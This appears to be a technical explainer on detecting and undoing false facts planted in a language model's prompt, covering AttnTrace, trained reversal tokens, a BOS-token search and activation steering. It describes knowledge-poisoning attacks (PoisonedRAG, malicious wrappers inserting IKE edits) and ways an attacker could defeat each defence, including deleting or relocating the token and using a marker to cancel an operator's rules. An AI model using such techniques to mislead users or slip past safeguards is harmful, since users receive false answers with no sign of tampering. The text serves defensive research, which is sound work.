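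A host or an honest wrapper may need to know which part of a long context produced a wrong answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) ranks the passages in a prompt by their apparent influence on an answer that somebody already knows or suspects is bad, perhaps because a user complained or a fact-checking system flagged it. The method can't detect a bad answer by itself, because it produces a ranking for any answer, good or bad.

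AttnTrace uses attention weights. As a language model processes a token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, which determines how much the earlier token contributes to the new token's internal representation. Every layer does this in several parallel units called heads. AttnTrace runs the prompt and answer through a model and averages the weights that the answer's tokens assign to each prompt token, across all layers and heads. The simplest way to score a passage would be to average these values over its tokens.

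Wang and colleagues found two problems with scoring each passage by its average attention weight. First, attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. Second, when several passages support the same answer, they share the attention and none stands out. To reduce this competition, AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the passages without the others present, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. If five of 50 passages are false, each random sample contains two of them on average.

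The closest test to an in-context edit is what Wang and colleagues call knowledge corruption, in which an attacker plants false passages in a database that a model consults before answering. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they used an existing attack, PoisonedRAG, to write five passages supporting a chosen wrong answer. The system retrieved 50 texts per question from databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million, and AttnTrace selected the five it ranked highest. The table compares AttnTrace with simple attention averaging and with TracLLM, an earlier method that repeatedly removes parts of the context and measures the effect on the answer. It gives the percentage of selected passages that were planted, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model.

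| Dataset | AttnTrace | TracLLM | Simple attention average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 | 89 | 87 |
| HotpotQA | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| MS-MARCO | 89 | 78 | 84 |

AttnTrace took 6 to 9 seconds per answer, compared with 96 to 144 seconds for TracLLM and under a second for the simple average. AttnTrace's speed is acceptable for investigating a complaint but slow for checking every answer before the user sees it.

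Even the wrapper usually cannot access the attention weights of commercial models. Wang and colleagues therefore used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in to trace answers from commercial models. In these tests on Natural Questions, the attacker planted three passages per question. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer without an attack, under attack, and after the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest were removed.

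| Model | No attack (%) | Under attack (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 72 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 76 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 | 42 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 51 | 11 |

GPT-5, which is newer than the models in the attack experiments described earlier, still gave the planted answer to 42% of the questions. Removing the suspect passages returned most models to about their normal rate, with Llama 3.1 70B the main exception. These figures measure only how often the planted answer appeared, not whether the new answer was correct or matched the one the model would have given without the attack. Removing five passages when only three were planted also discards at least two harmless ones each time, and one of them may have contained the right answer.

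Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by optimising a malicious text to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention. AttnTrace still found the text in every successful attack. However, the text contained injected instructions, and the result might be different for a plain false statement. They did not test IKE prompts, where the false entry looks just like the demonstrations around it.

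## Training a reversal token

Detecting an edit doesn't restore the original answer. Deleting the edit prompt would restore it, but users can't delete text that the wrapper adds to their query, and the host often can't tell which text to delete. Youssef and colleagues therefore tried to cancel the edit without removing the edit prompt. They insert a reversal token between the edit prompt and the query, which is meant to make the model answer as though the query stood alone. The more successful version is a continuous token, a learned vector that matches no word in the vocabulary. They also searched for discrete tokens, existing vocabulary entries with the same effect, but found them much less reliably.

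### Prompt tuning

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B stores 4,096 numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. The later layers can process any list of that length, whether or not it belongs to a real word. An engineer can therefore add a new embedding and adjust its values until the model behaves as desired.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed this method under the name prompt tuning. They put up to 150 new embeddings in front of the input and trained them for one task at a time. The model stayed frozen, meaning that none of its own weights changed. As in ordinary training, backpropagation works backwards from the error in the output through the whole network to calculate adjustments, but training applies them only to the new embeddings.

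Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, with eight language-understanding tasks. On the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, it did as well as training all the weights while adjusting over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. On smaller models it did worse than full training. Most model sizes needed more than one added embedding, but the largest did well with only one. The embeddings' starting values made a large difference on small models and almost none on the largest. Both patterns also appear with reversal tokens.

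A reversal token has to do something harder than these embeddings, which come at the front of the prompt and steer the model towards a task. It comes in the middle and has to weaken the influence of the text before it. In the models that Youssef and colleagues tested, each token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. The reversal token therefore cannot change the model's representation of the edit prompt, and the query can still attend to that representation directly. The token can only change how much information the query takes from the edit, or counteract that information.

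### The two-part loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the current output is from the desired one. Youssef and colleagues build theirs from three probability distributions over the next token, all computed by the same frozen model. With t for the reversal token, they are:

- P_o, the original output, from the clean prompt p(s, r)
- P_r, the reversed output, from p_edit(s, r, o′) ⊕ t ⊕ p(s, r)
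- P_n, the output when there is a reversal token but no edit, from t ⊕ p(s, r)

The loss is the sum of two KL divergences. A KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

L = KL[P_r || P_o] + KL[P_n || P_o]

The first term pulls the output for the edited prompt back towards the original. If training used only the second term, a token vector with no influence on the model would score perfectly, because it would make P_n equal to P_o, but it would leave every edit in place.

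The second term protects clean prompts. Without it, the token would appear in training only after an edit prompt, and training would not penalise a vector that also disrupts ordinary answers. Users who can't see the full prompt would have to attach the token to every query. Most of their queries are presumably unedited, so most of the damage would occur when nobody was attacking them. Youssef and colleagues report no experiment that drops either term for continuous tokens, so both predictions are inferred from the formula. Even with both terms, the token changed the answers to between 9% and 16% of clean prompts on average.

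Neither term requires anyone to know the correct answer. The host can produce the target P_o by running the query without the edit prompt and recording the output. The target also contains more information than a single answer, because it includes the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

### An example with three words

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "French", "English" and "German", and an edit has changed the answer to the Darrieux query from "French" to "English". The last column gives the divergence from the original distribution.

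| Prompt | French | English | German | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edit prompt and query | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Edit prompt, reversal token and query | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The formula takes each word's probability in the new distribution, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and original probabilities, and adds up the results:

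- without the token: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) = −0.139 + 1.978 − 0.035 ≈ 1.80
- with the token: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.09 + 0.14 + 0 = 0.05

"English" adds 1.98 to the total, and the other two words lower it slightly because the edit made them less likely. The formula gives most weight to words that are likely in the new distribution, so the penalty is heavy when the edit makes a word likely that was unlikely under the original model. The penalty for the opposite fault is smaller. A token that raised "French" to 1 and reduced the other two words to 0 would produce a divergence of only 0.22. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping the two distributions would change the 1.80 to 2.07.

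Suppose the token shifts the clean prompt's probabilities slightly, to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The second term of the loss is then about 0.01, and the total loss is about 0.06. Training would keep adjusting the token's numbers to reduce this total, averaged over many facts.

### How often the original answer returned

Youssef and colleagues used the same three models and CounterFact data as for their detector. They trained for three epochs (passes through the training data) using the default settings of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. They tried between one and ten reversal tokens and repeated each setting with five random seeds, which fix the random choices made during a run.

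All the experiments in the study took only roughly ten days on one Nvidia A100 processor. The published results cover 750 training runs, including those for discrete tokens and a second dataset, so each run took about 20 minutes on average.

The score is matching accuracy, the share of queries on which the defended and original outputs have the same most probable next token. Without a reversal token, matching accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.2%. The table gives the mean over five seeds for continuous tokens, with the standard deviation in brackets.

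| Reversal tokens | GPT2-XL (%) | GPT-J (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 (22.4) | 79.5 (1.0) | 82.4 (0.9) |
| 2 | 62.0 (21.3) | 79.4 (1.0) | 82.8 (1.5) |
| 3 | 45.0 (21.4) | 79.9 (1.0) | 83.2 (1.3) |
| 4 | 62.8 (22.3) | 80.6 (0.8) | 83.5 (1.0) |
| 5 | 71.6 (14.8) | 80.4 (0.7) | 83.9 (0.9) |
| 6 | 69.1 (14.1) | 80.9 (0.6) | 83.3 (0.9) |
| 7 | 75.5 (7.9) | 81.4 (0.6) | 84.1 (1.8) |
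| 8 | 78.1 (5.0) | 81.7 (1.4) | 84.5 (0.8) |
| 9 | 73.7 (6.2) | 81.9 (0.9) | 84.6 (1.1) |
| 10 | 71.6 (12.7) | 82.5 (1.1) | 84.4 (1.0) |
| Average | 66.7 (14.8) | 80.8 (0.9) | 83.7 (1.1) |

Using ten reversal tokens instead of one adds only three percentage points on GPT-J and two on Llama 3.1. On Llama 3.1, a single token, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers, restores the original next token for about four in five edited queries, even though the prompt still contains hundreds of tokens that push the model towards a different answer.

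Training is much less predictable on GPT2-XL. With one token, the best of five seeds reached 77.6%, but the mean was 20 points lower. The best seed on GPT-J reached 80.8%, so the two models differ by only three points on their best runs but by 22 on average. A good vector evidently exists for GPT2-XL, but training often fails to find it. A defender could train several tokens and keep the best, provided they chose it on separate validation data. The study's highest scores slightly overestimate what that defender would get, because they are the best of five seeds on the test data itself.

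Youssef and colleagues suggest that reversal may be easier in larger models because they have more capacity. Lester and colleagues' results support this, since their largest model was also the least sensitive to starting values and needed only one embedding. But Lester and colleagues compared sizes within one model family, whereas GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 also differ in training data and design. The optimiser's settings may also have contributed. Adam's usual default learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is 0.001, while Lester and colleagues used 0.3 with a different optimiser. Small adjustments over three epochs could leave a token close to a poor starting point. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two larger models varied little, presumably with the same settings.

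The study's abstract reports over 80% accuracy in recovering original outputs "across multiple LLMs". That holds for the averages on GPT-J and Llama 3.1. On GPT2-XL, no setting averaged above 80%, and only the best seeds passed it.

Even on Llama 3.1, a single reversal token failed to restore the original answer for about 176 of every 1,000 edited queries. The published scores don't separate failures that still produced the planted object from those that produced something else. Some failures may be trivial. If the original model gave two words almost the same probability, a tiny change could swap their order and count as a mismatch even though the divergence was close to zero.

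The figures come from training and testing on full IKE prompts, so the token may have learned to cancel the effect of a long series of "New Fact" demonstrations rather than of any preceding text. With shorter prompts and a second dataset, MQuAKE, recovery was better on the GPT models but worse on Llama 3.1.

### Where the token has to go

In the experiments, the researchers wrote the whole prompt and could put the token anywhere. In deployment, the token must come after the edit, because it can cancel only what precedes it. It must also come before the query, or the model would learn to disregard the query along with the edit. The model also needs an embedding for the token, which only the host can add.

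The user or a browser extension therefore has to attach the token before the wrapper adds its own text. But neither can send the model a new vector, because an ordinary API accepts text and converts it into tokens that the model already has. The host would first have to train the token, assign it an unusual string and publish that string. Users could then add the string before their questions, and the model would convert it into the trained embedding.

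The host could try to provide the whole defence itself by inserting the token when a prompt arrives, but it would need to know where the user's words begin. Many chat APIs separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages, so the host could place the token at the start of the latest user message. This might stop an intruder who can alter only the instructions, but a malicious wrapper could write the edit into the user message, after the token.

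Putting the token at the very front of the prompt wouldn't help either, because it would have nothing before it to cancel. The second term of the loss also trains the token to have as little effect as possible when it comes first.

For a related defence, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five new embeddings to make a model ignore instructions hidden in the documents or web pages it reads. The host trains and releases the embeddings, and the application's developer puts them before the entire input. This avoids the placement problem because the developer is honest and the hostile text comes from outside, but in the scenario Youssef and colleagues describe, the developer of the wrapper may be the attacker.

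A dishonest wrapper can bypass a reversal token in several ways. The table shows what the model might receive after a user sends the token followed by a query.

| Order of the text | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Edit, token, query | The arrangement used in training; the original answer returns for roughly 80% of queries on the two larger models |
| Edit, query | The wrapper has removed the token, so the edit works as if there were no defence |
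| Token, query, edit | The edit follows the token, which has no training in cancelling later text |
| Token, edit, query | The wrapper has inserted the edit behind the token, with the same problem |
| Edit, token, query, edit, query | The wrapper has repeated both parts after the token, and the model answers the second copy |

Youssef and colleagues tested only the first two arrangements. The results for the others are inferred from how the token works and may not hold exactly, but there is no reason to expect those arrangements to offer protection. Removing the token is easiest for the attacker, since deleting a known string takes one line of code. The user would receive a fluent answer with no sign that the token was missing.

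The host could confirm to the user that the token had arrived in the right place, but only through a channel that the wrapper couldn't tamper with, such as a signed message. The host could use the same channel to show the user the full prompt, which would expose the edit and make the token unnecessary.

The token is more useful if the wrapper is honest and an intruder has access to only part of the prompt. Suppose a help desk retrieves a page from its product manual where somebody has planted a false sentence. The help desk's software can put the token between the page and the customer's question. But if the token works as intended, the model will also ignore the rest of the page and give the customer its stored answer, which may be worthless for a question about a new product. Youssef and colleagues don't report how their token affects context that the user needs. Their loss has no term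 for preserving such context, because every training prompt has either an edit before the token or nothing before it.

### Attackers who know about the token

Youssef and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Every edit prompt in their experiments was an ordinary IKE prompt, written without regard to the token that followed it. This is a serious gap because the token can't stay secret. Users need the published string to attach the token to their queries, and a malicious wrapper receives the string with every such query.

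An attacker could use this knowledge without removing or moving the token. IKE teaches a model by demonstration, so the attacker might insert the published string between the new fact and the completed sentence in each of the 32 demonstrations. The model would then see repeated examples in which the new fact still holds after the token. We don't know whether this would defeat the trained vector, but testing it would take little compute. An attacker who also had a copy of the model could search automatically for an edit prompt that still works when the token follows it.

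Chen, Wang and colleagues assume an informed attacker, who knows the exact embeddings of the defensive tokens but can't change them. On their largest benchmark, manually designed injections succeeded only 0.24% of the time, averaged over four models. When the attack used gradients to optimise its text against the model, it succeeded 48.8% of the time with the tokens and 95.2% without them. These figures are for injected instructions, so they don't predict how well a reversal token would work against a false fact. They do show that a trained-token defence can look much better when it is tested only against attacks that weren't optimised to beat it.

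### Later uses of the method

Mao and colleagues applied the founding study's approach to in-context edits as part of EditRisk-Bench. They found that it could partly restore the original outputs, especially on larger models, but that it was unstable and depended on the prompting strategy. Larger models also had the advantage in the founding study. The instability is harder to interpret because Mao and colleagues refer only to "prompt-based reversal techniques", without specifying whether the tokens were continuous or discrete. In the founding study, discrete tokens were unstable on both GPT models, while continuous tokens were unstable only on GPT2-XL.

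## Looking for an ordinary token that does the same

A continuous reversal token works only if the model's host has added it to the vocabulary. A discrete token already has an embedding, so users could type it in front of their question without waiting for the host to train anything. Youssef and colleagues therefore also searched the existing vocabularies of their three models for tokens that cancel an in-context edit.

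Ordinary training can't find such an entry directly because it improves a vector through many tiny adjustments, and almost no vector between the fixed vocabulary entries matches a word. Earlier search methods tested promising entries at every training step, which takes a lot of computation. Youssef and colleagues instead train a continuous vector that stays near the vocabulary, and replace it with a real entry only at the end.

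### The three-step search

The search assumes that certain dimensions of an embedding, meaning certain positions in its list of numbers, control how much the model relies on earlier text. The first step tries to find them. It starts from the embedding of an existing token and tunes it with this loss:

L₁ = (1 − λ) KL[P_r || P_o] + λ D(t_start, t_tuned)

The KL divergence is the first term of the loss for continuous tokens. D is a cosine distance that penalises the token for moving away from its starting point. It is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. This loss should change the vector mainly in the dimensions where a change helps to cancel the edit. Youssef and colleagues ran this step with five random seeds and continued with the run that had the median accuracy.

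They then turn the changes into two sets of weights. The weight w is each dimension's share of the total change. The weight w̄ does the opposite: it takes the reciprocal of each w and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only four dimensions, the calculation might look like this:

| Dimension | Change during tuning | w | w̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
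| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.375 |

Dimension 1 changed most, so the search treats it as the most relevant to ignoring context.

The second step trains a reversal token t with a joint loss:

L₂ = (1 − λ) L + λ × the average of D(t ⊙ w̄, vᵢ ⊙ w̄) over the vocabulary

L is the two-part loss for continuous tokens, including the term that protects clean prompts. The vector vᵢ is the embedding of the i-th vocabulary entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension. Because w̄ is small for dimension 1, the token can change there with little penalty, but in dimensions 3 and 4 it has to stay close to the vocabulary.

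The third step replaces the trained vector with a real token. It ranks the vocabulary entries by cosine similarity to the vector, this time weighted by w so that dimension 1 counts most. It then tests the ten nearest entries on validation data and keeps the one with the lowest L. The method works the same way for several reversal tokens.

Two features of the formulas may make the search less effective. The distance term in L₂ averages over the whole vocabulary, so it is lowest when the token points in the vocabulary's average direction, where there may be no real word. The reciprocals can also produce extreme weights. If one of Llama 3.1's 4,096 dimensions changed a thousandth as much as each of the others, it would receive about 20% of the total w̄. D multiplies both vectors by w̄, so the weight counts twice. Assuming embedding values of similar size, that one dimension would outweigh all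 the others combined by more than 200 to 1. Youssef and colleagues don't report whether anything like this happened.

### Runs that work and runs that fail

The table gives matching accuracy on edited queries for the two GPT models. Each mean covers five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Reversal tokens | GPT2-XL mean (%) | GPT2-XL best (%) | GPT-J mean (%) | GPT-J best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
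| 1 | 18.2 (32.2) | 75.7 | 15.1 (25.7) | 61.1 |
| 2 | 43.3 (35.8) | 73.1 | 33.3 (26.9) | 60.5 |
| 3 | 18.7 (31.6) | 75.1 | 42.2 (22.0) | 58.8 |
| 4 | 32.3 (36.6) | 75.0 | 36.8 (32.9) | 70.7 |
| 5 | 46.2 (38.0) | 78.0 | 47.3 (30.6) | 73.1 |
| 6 | 44.8 (35.7) | 74.6 | 64.1 (8.5) | 71.3 |
| 7 | 46.0 (37.2) | 76.3 | 46.3 (22.0) | 67.3 |
| 8 | 44.5 (36.7) | 74.0 | 47.2 (19.0) | 65.2 |
| 9 | 57.5 (28.5) | 78.6 | 54.5 (9.8) | 62.7 |
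| 10 | 31.6 (38.0) | 76.2 | 42.3 (24.6) | 67.2 |
| Average | 38.3 (35.0) | 75.7 | 42.9 (22.2) | 65.8 |

The highest scores, 78.6% on GPT2-XL and 73.1% on GPT-J, are each the best of 50 runs. On Llama 3.1, no run exceeded 0.9%, and the average was 0.6%, the same as with no defence. Yet a single continuous token restored about 82% of the original answers on that model. So a vector that counteracts edits on Llama 3.1 does exist, but the search didn't find an ordinary token that does the same.

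On GPT2-XL the means are misleading, because most runs either worked well or failed almost completely. With one token, the five runs scored 3.5%, 3.7%, 3.8%, 4.1% and 75.7%. The four failed runs ended with "cellaneous", "Henry", "UCLA" and "NETWORK". The successful run ended with the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a special token that marks the start of a text. On GPT-J, BOS scored 61.1%, while the other four runs ended with "a" (twice), "d" and an opening bracket, and none scored above 4%. With more tokens, some GPT-J runs fell in between, including two ten-token runs that scored 44.0% and 46.1%.

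Youssef and colleagues also list the tokens from their runs with five, seven and ten reversal tokens. Together with the single-token runs, that makes 20 runs per model, and sorting them by whether they include BOS explains most of the spread:

| Model | Runs with BOS | Their accuracy (%) | Runs without BOS | Their accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 9 | 68.5 to 78.0 | 11 | 3.5 to 5.8 |
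| GPT-J | 14 | 14.1 to 73.1 | 6 | 1.4 to 4.0 |

No set of ordinary words cancelled the edits in these runs. The words around BOS made little difference on GPT2-XL, but apparently could do harm on GPT-J. Its worst run with BOS put BOS first, followed by six stray tokens, including "Azerb", "brist" and "and". With five tokens, the three best runs all had BOS last, directly before the query. This is likely because the model treats anything after BOS as the start of a new text, so it treats the query as a continuation of gibberish. But the sample is small, and one GPT-J run reached 67.2% with several tokens after the last BOS.

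Discrete tokens also did more harm on clean prompts, where they changed 24% to 30% of answers on average, compared with 9% to 16% for continuous tokens. On Llama 3.1, discrete tokens changed about a quarter of the answers to clean prompts while reversing almost no edits.

### Leaving out each part of the loss

Youssef and colleagues repeated the search without the cosine term and then without the KL term. The table gives the mean accuracy across all token counts.

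| Loss | GPT2-XL (%) | GPT-J (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 38.3 | 42.9 | 0.6 |
| Without the cosine term | 46.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Without the KL term | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| No reversal token | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Without the KL term, nothing in the search favours a token that cancels edits, and accuracy falls to about what it is with no defence. The final step still picked the best of ten candidates on validation data, but evidently none of them worked well.

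The cosine term made a large difference only on GPT-J. Without it, no GPT-J run exceeded 8%, so the search presumably never picked BOS in a useful position. Youssef and colleagues think the learned vectors drifted away from the natural tokens that help. On GPT2-XL, the mean was higher without the term, but this is weak evidence that the term does harm. If a GPT2-XL run scores about 75% with BOS and 4% without BOS, the means correspond to finding BOS in roughly 24 of 50 runs with the cosine term and 30 of 50 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

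Youssef and colleagues say it is an open question whether Llama 3.1 has any suitable token. Trying every entry in the vocabulary should settle this for single tokens. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* gives that model's vocabulary as 50,257 entries and explains that the model can reuse its earlier computations on a text. A tester could therefore process each edit prompt once and then run only the candidate token and the short query after it. Screening the whole vocabulary on 20 edited queries would take about a million of these short runs. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is more than twice as large, but the work should still fit within the ten days of processor time that the original study took. Testing every pair of tokens would take far more work, because GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about 2.5 billion pairs.

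### A marker between documents

BOS probably works on the GPT models because of how developers prepare training text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers join documents end to end with a marker between them, then cut the result into sequences of fixed length. One sequence might contain the end of a recipe and the beginning of a court judgment. The model can attend to the recipe while it predicts the judgment, so it has to learn that text before the marker doesn't help predict what follows.

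OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way, with only an end-of-text marker separating the documents. If GPT-2 and GPT-J were trained similarly, they would have had many chances to learn to ignore the text before the marker. GPT-2 uses the same token for this marker and BOS, according to Hugging Face's documentation. An edit prompt followed by BOS and a query should therefore look like two unrelated documents to GPT2-XL.

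The model doesn't learn this separation perfectly. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that earlier documents in a sequence can distract a model during training, and that performance improves significantly if the model can't attend to them. Imperfect separation would fit the finding that BOS, used as a single reversal token, failed to restore the original answer for about a quarter of edited queries on GPT2-XL and two fifths on GPT-J.

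### Why it failed on Llama

Youssef and colleagues also tried BOS on Llama 3.1, without success. They suggest that the model's training may have been different, and Meta's account supports this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used an attention mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. A model trained with this mask can't read the previous document, so it never has to learn to ignore it. The paper also reports that the mask had limited impact in standard pre-training, but this probably refers to general performance, in which case it doesn't show what the model learned about BOS.

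Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama models have BOS as the first token of every sequence. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) notes that Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, puts BOS at the start of a prompt by default. If BOS were also the reversal token, an edited prompt would contain two copies, the second after hundreds of readable tokens. Llama 3.1 has presumably had little or no training on such a prompt.

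Peng and colleagues also found that in Llama 3.1, the first position matters more than the token that fills it. Language models tend to direct a large share of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads gave the first position more than 30% of their attention 93.7% of the time with BOS and 89.4% of the time without it, and from the third layer onwards there was almost no difference. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the first token having no earlier tokens to attend to. Its internal representation therefore contains no mixture of other text, and the first two layers turn this difference into a strong, stable signal. A copy of BOS in the middle of a prompt does have earlier tokens to attend to, so it shouldn't produce the same signal.

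Training can considerably change the marker's role. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports results from several small models of about 120 million parameters, trained with different rules for placing markers. When BOS had always come first in training, removing it at test time raised the average prediction error (loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. When the training text had markers only between documents, leaving out the marker at the start made almost no difference (2.70 against 2.69). None of these tests put a marker between a false statement and a question, so they don't show that Meta's mask caused the failure on Llama 3.1. A direct test would be to train two small models that differ only in the mask, give both an edit prompt followed by the marker, and compare how often the original answer returns.

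Llama 3.1's end-of-text token is also worth testing. Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for the beginning and end of a text, whereas GPT-2 uses one for both. On GPT2-XL, that token may have worked because it signalled the end of the edit prompt rather than the start of the query. Youssef and colleagues report trying only the beginning token on Llama 3.1.

Even on the GPT models, BOS isn't quite the ordinary token the search was meant to find. Hosts have good reason to strip such markers from users' text or treat them as plain characters. If a marker makes the model disregard everything before it, a user could type it to cancel a help desk's rules as easily as to cancel a malicious edit. A published continuous token would create the same problem.

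### What changes inside GPT2-XL

Youssef and colleagues looked for signs of how BOS works by examining GPT2-XL with and without it. They first added BOS to their layer-by-layer test, which tracks the rank of the model's final answer, averaged over 2,000 prompts. That answer would be "French" for a clean Darrieux prompt and "English" for a successfully edited one.

When BOS follows the edit prompt, the average rank of the eventual answer keeps changing until the last layer, as it does with a clean prompt, instead of settling after layer 29. BOS also changes the rank in the early layers. At one of them, the answer ranks 10,989th on average with the edit alone and 5,275th with BOS. Youssef and colleagues take this as a sign that BOS helps the model filter out possible answers from the edit prompt.

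This interpretation goes further than the measurements support. The two conditions mostly have different final answers, so the comparison follows "English" in one and "French" in the other, and a difference in their early ranks may reflect the words themselves. BOS restores the original answer in about three quarters of cases, so the later layers should resemble those for a clean prompt whatever the mechanism. The resemblance may therefore be a result of the reversal rather than its cause.

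The second analysis measured attention to the query in 100 examples. Adding an edit prompt reduced it to 15% of its level with a clean prompt, and inserting BOS raised it to 38%. Some decline is unavoidable because each token's attention weights must add up to 1 and the edit makes the input about a hundred times longer. The query makes up less than 1% of the edited input, so 15% is far more than it would get if attention were spread evenly.

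The attention sink, the extra attention that goes to the first token of the input, also complicates the comparison. In a clean prompt that token is the start of the query, but in an edited prompt it is the start of the edit. Part of the fall to 15% may therefore come from the query's new position rather than from the false fact.

A large attention weight also doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token receives heavy attention even though its value vector, the information it passes to other tokens, is unusually small. The rise from 15% to 38% is consistent with GPT2-XL relying less on the edit and more on the query, but it could also accompany a change elsewhere in the network.

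Two further comparisons would strengthen the evidence. Inserting "Henry" instead of BOS would show how much attention to the query rises when the inserted token doesn't undo the edit. Comparing the prompts where BOS restored the answer with those where it didn't would show whether the rise is associated with restoring the answer. To establish cause, researchers would have to change the attention heads directly and see whether the answer changes.

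## Steering the model back to its stored knowledge

A reversal token changes a model's internal vectors through the input. The host can also change those vectors directly while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. Steering requires the same full access to the model as training a reversal token, but a dishonest wrapper can't disable it by deleting or moving a token, because the host makes the change on its own machines after the prompt arrives.

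### The residual stream and attention heads

A language model keeps a vector for every token in the prompt. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model calculates the next-token probabilities from the final vector at the last position. For the Darrieux query, that vector must contain the information that makes "French" or "English" the most probable answer.

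Each attention head adds information from earlier tokens to the residual stream at the current position. The rest of each layer, a feed-forward network, processes every position separately, so only attention heads can carry "English" from the edit prompt to the end of the query. To stop this, an engineer can overwrite part of the residual stream, rescale or delete a head's output, or prevent a head from attending to certain tokens.

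### One direction for context or memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single internal setting that determines whether a model answers from its prompt or from its parametric knowledge. In their task, the model receives a false context ("Paris is in England"), a question ("Where is Paris?"), and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The right answer is "France" under the first instruction and "England" under the second. Pair accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under both instructions.

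Most of the data came from BaseFakepedia, a collection of false paragraphs that a language model wrote about 23 kinds of fact. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on this task and compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the attention outputs at the last position with those from the other prompt. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the answer from the context had a low probability until after layer 24. They conclude that the model selects which source to use by about layer 16 and retrieves the answer later.

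A choice between two sources might correspond to a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, Minder and colleagues trained a vector u of length 1, keeping the model's weights fixed. During training, they took the part of one prompt's residual stream vector that lies along u and used it to replace the corresponding part of a second prompt's vector, leaving the rest of the second vector unchanged. They adjusted u until this swap produced the answer that matched the first prompt's instruction.

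Once training has found u, the host no longer needs a second prompt. At layer 16, in the last position, it replaces h with

h_new = (I − uuᵀ)h + c·u

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term removes the component of h along u, and the second replaces it with a component of chosen value c. Minder and colleagues used validation data to choose c = 6 to make the model follow the context and c = −6 to make it follow its memory.

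Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 3). The component of h along u is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84), and adding −6u gives (−2.48, −5.64). The new vector has a component of −6 along u, and the part at right angles to u is unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 dimensions, and the formula sets its component along only one direction.

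The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with the instruction removed from the prompt and c set by hand, compared with 95% with the written instruction and no steering. The same direction worked on the ordinary instruction-following model, which had never been trained on the task, and gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above that model's accuracy with written instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and these also transferred to other versions of the same model.

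A defender needs only the −6 setting. A pair counts only if both settings succeed, so the −6 setting must have produced the dataset's context-independent answer at least 73% of the time on the ordinary instruction-following model, which is a strong result for changing one number in one layer.

On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no conversational training, pair accuracy was 0% without examples in the prompt. With ten worked examples, steering did better than written instructions. IKE prompts also contain worked examples, but those examples teach the model to adopt the new fact, so neither result helps much in predicting how steering would affect an IKE edit. All three datasets in the study supply a context with every question, so the scores don't show how many ordinary answers would change if the host left the setting at −6 for clean prompts.

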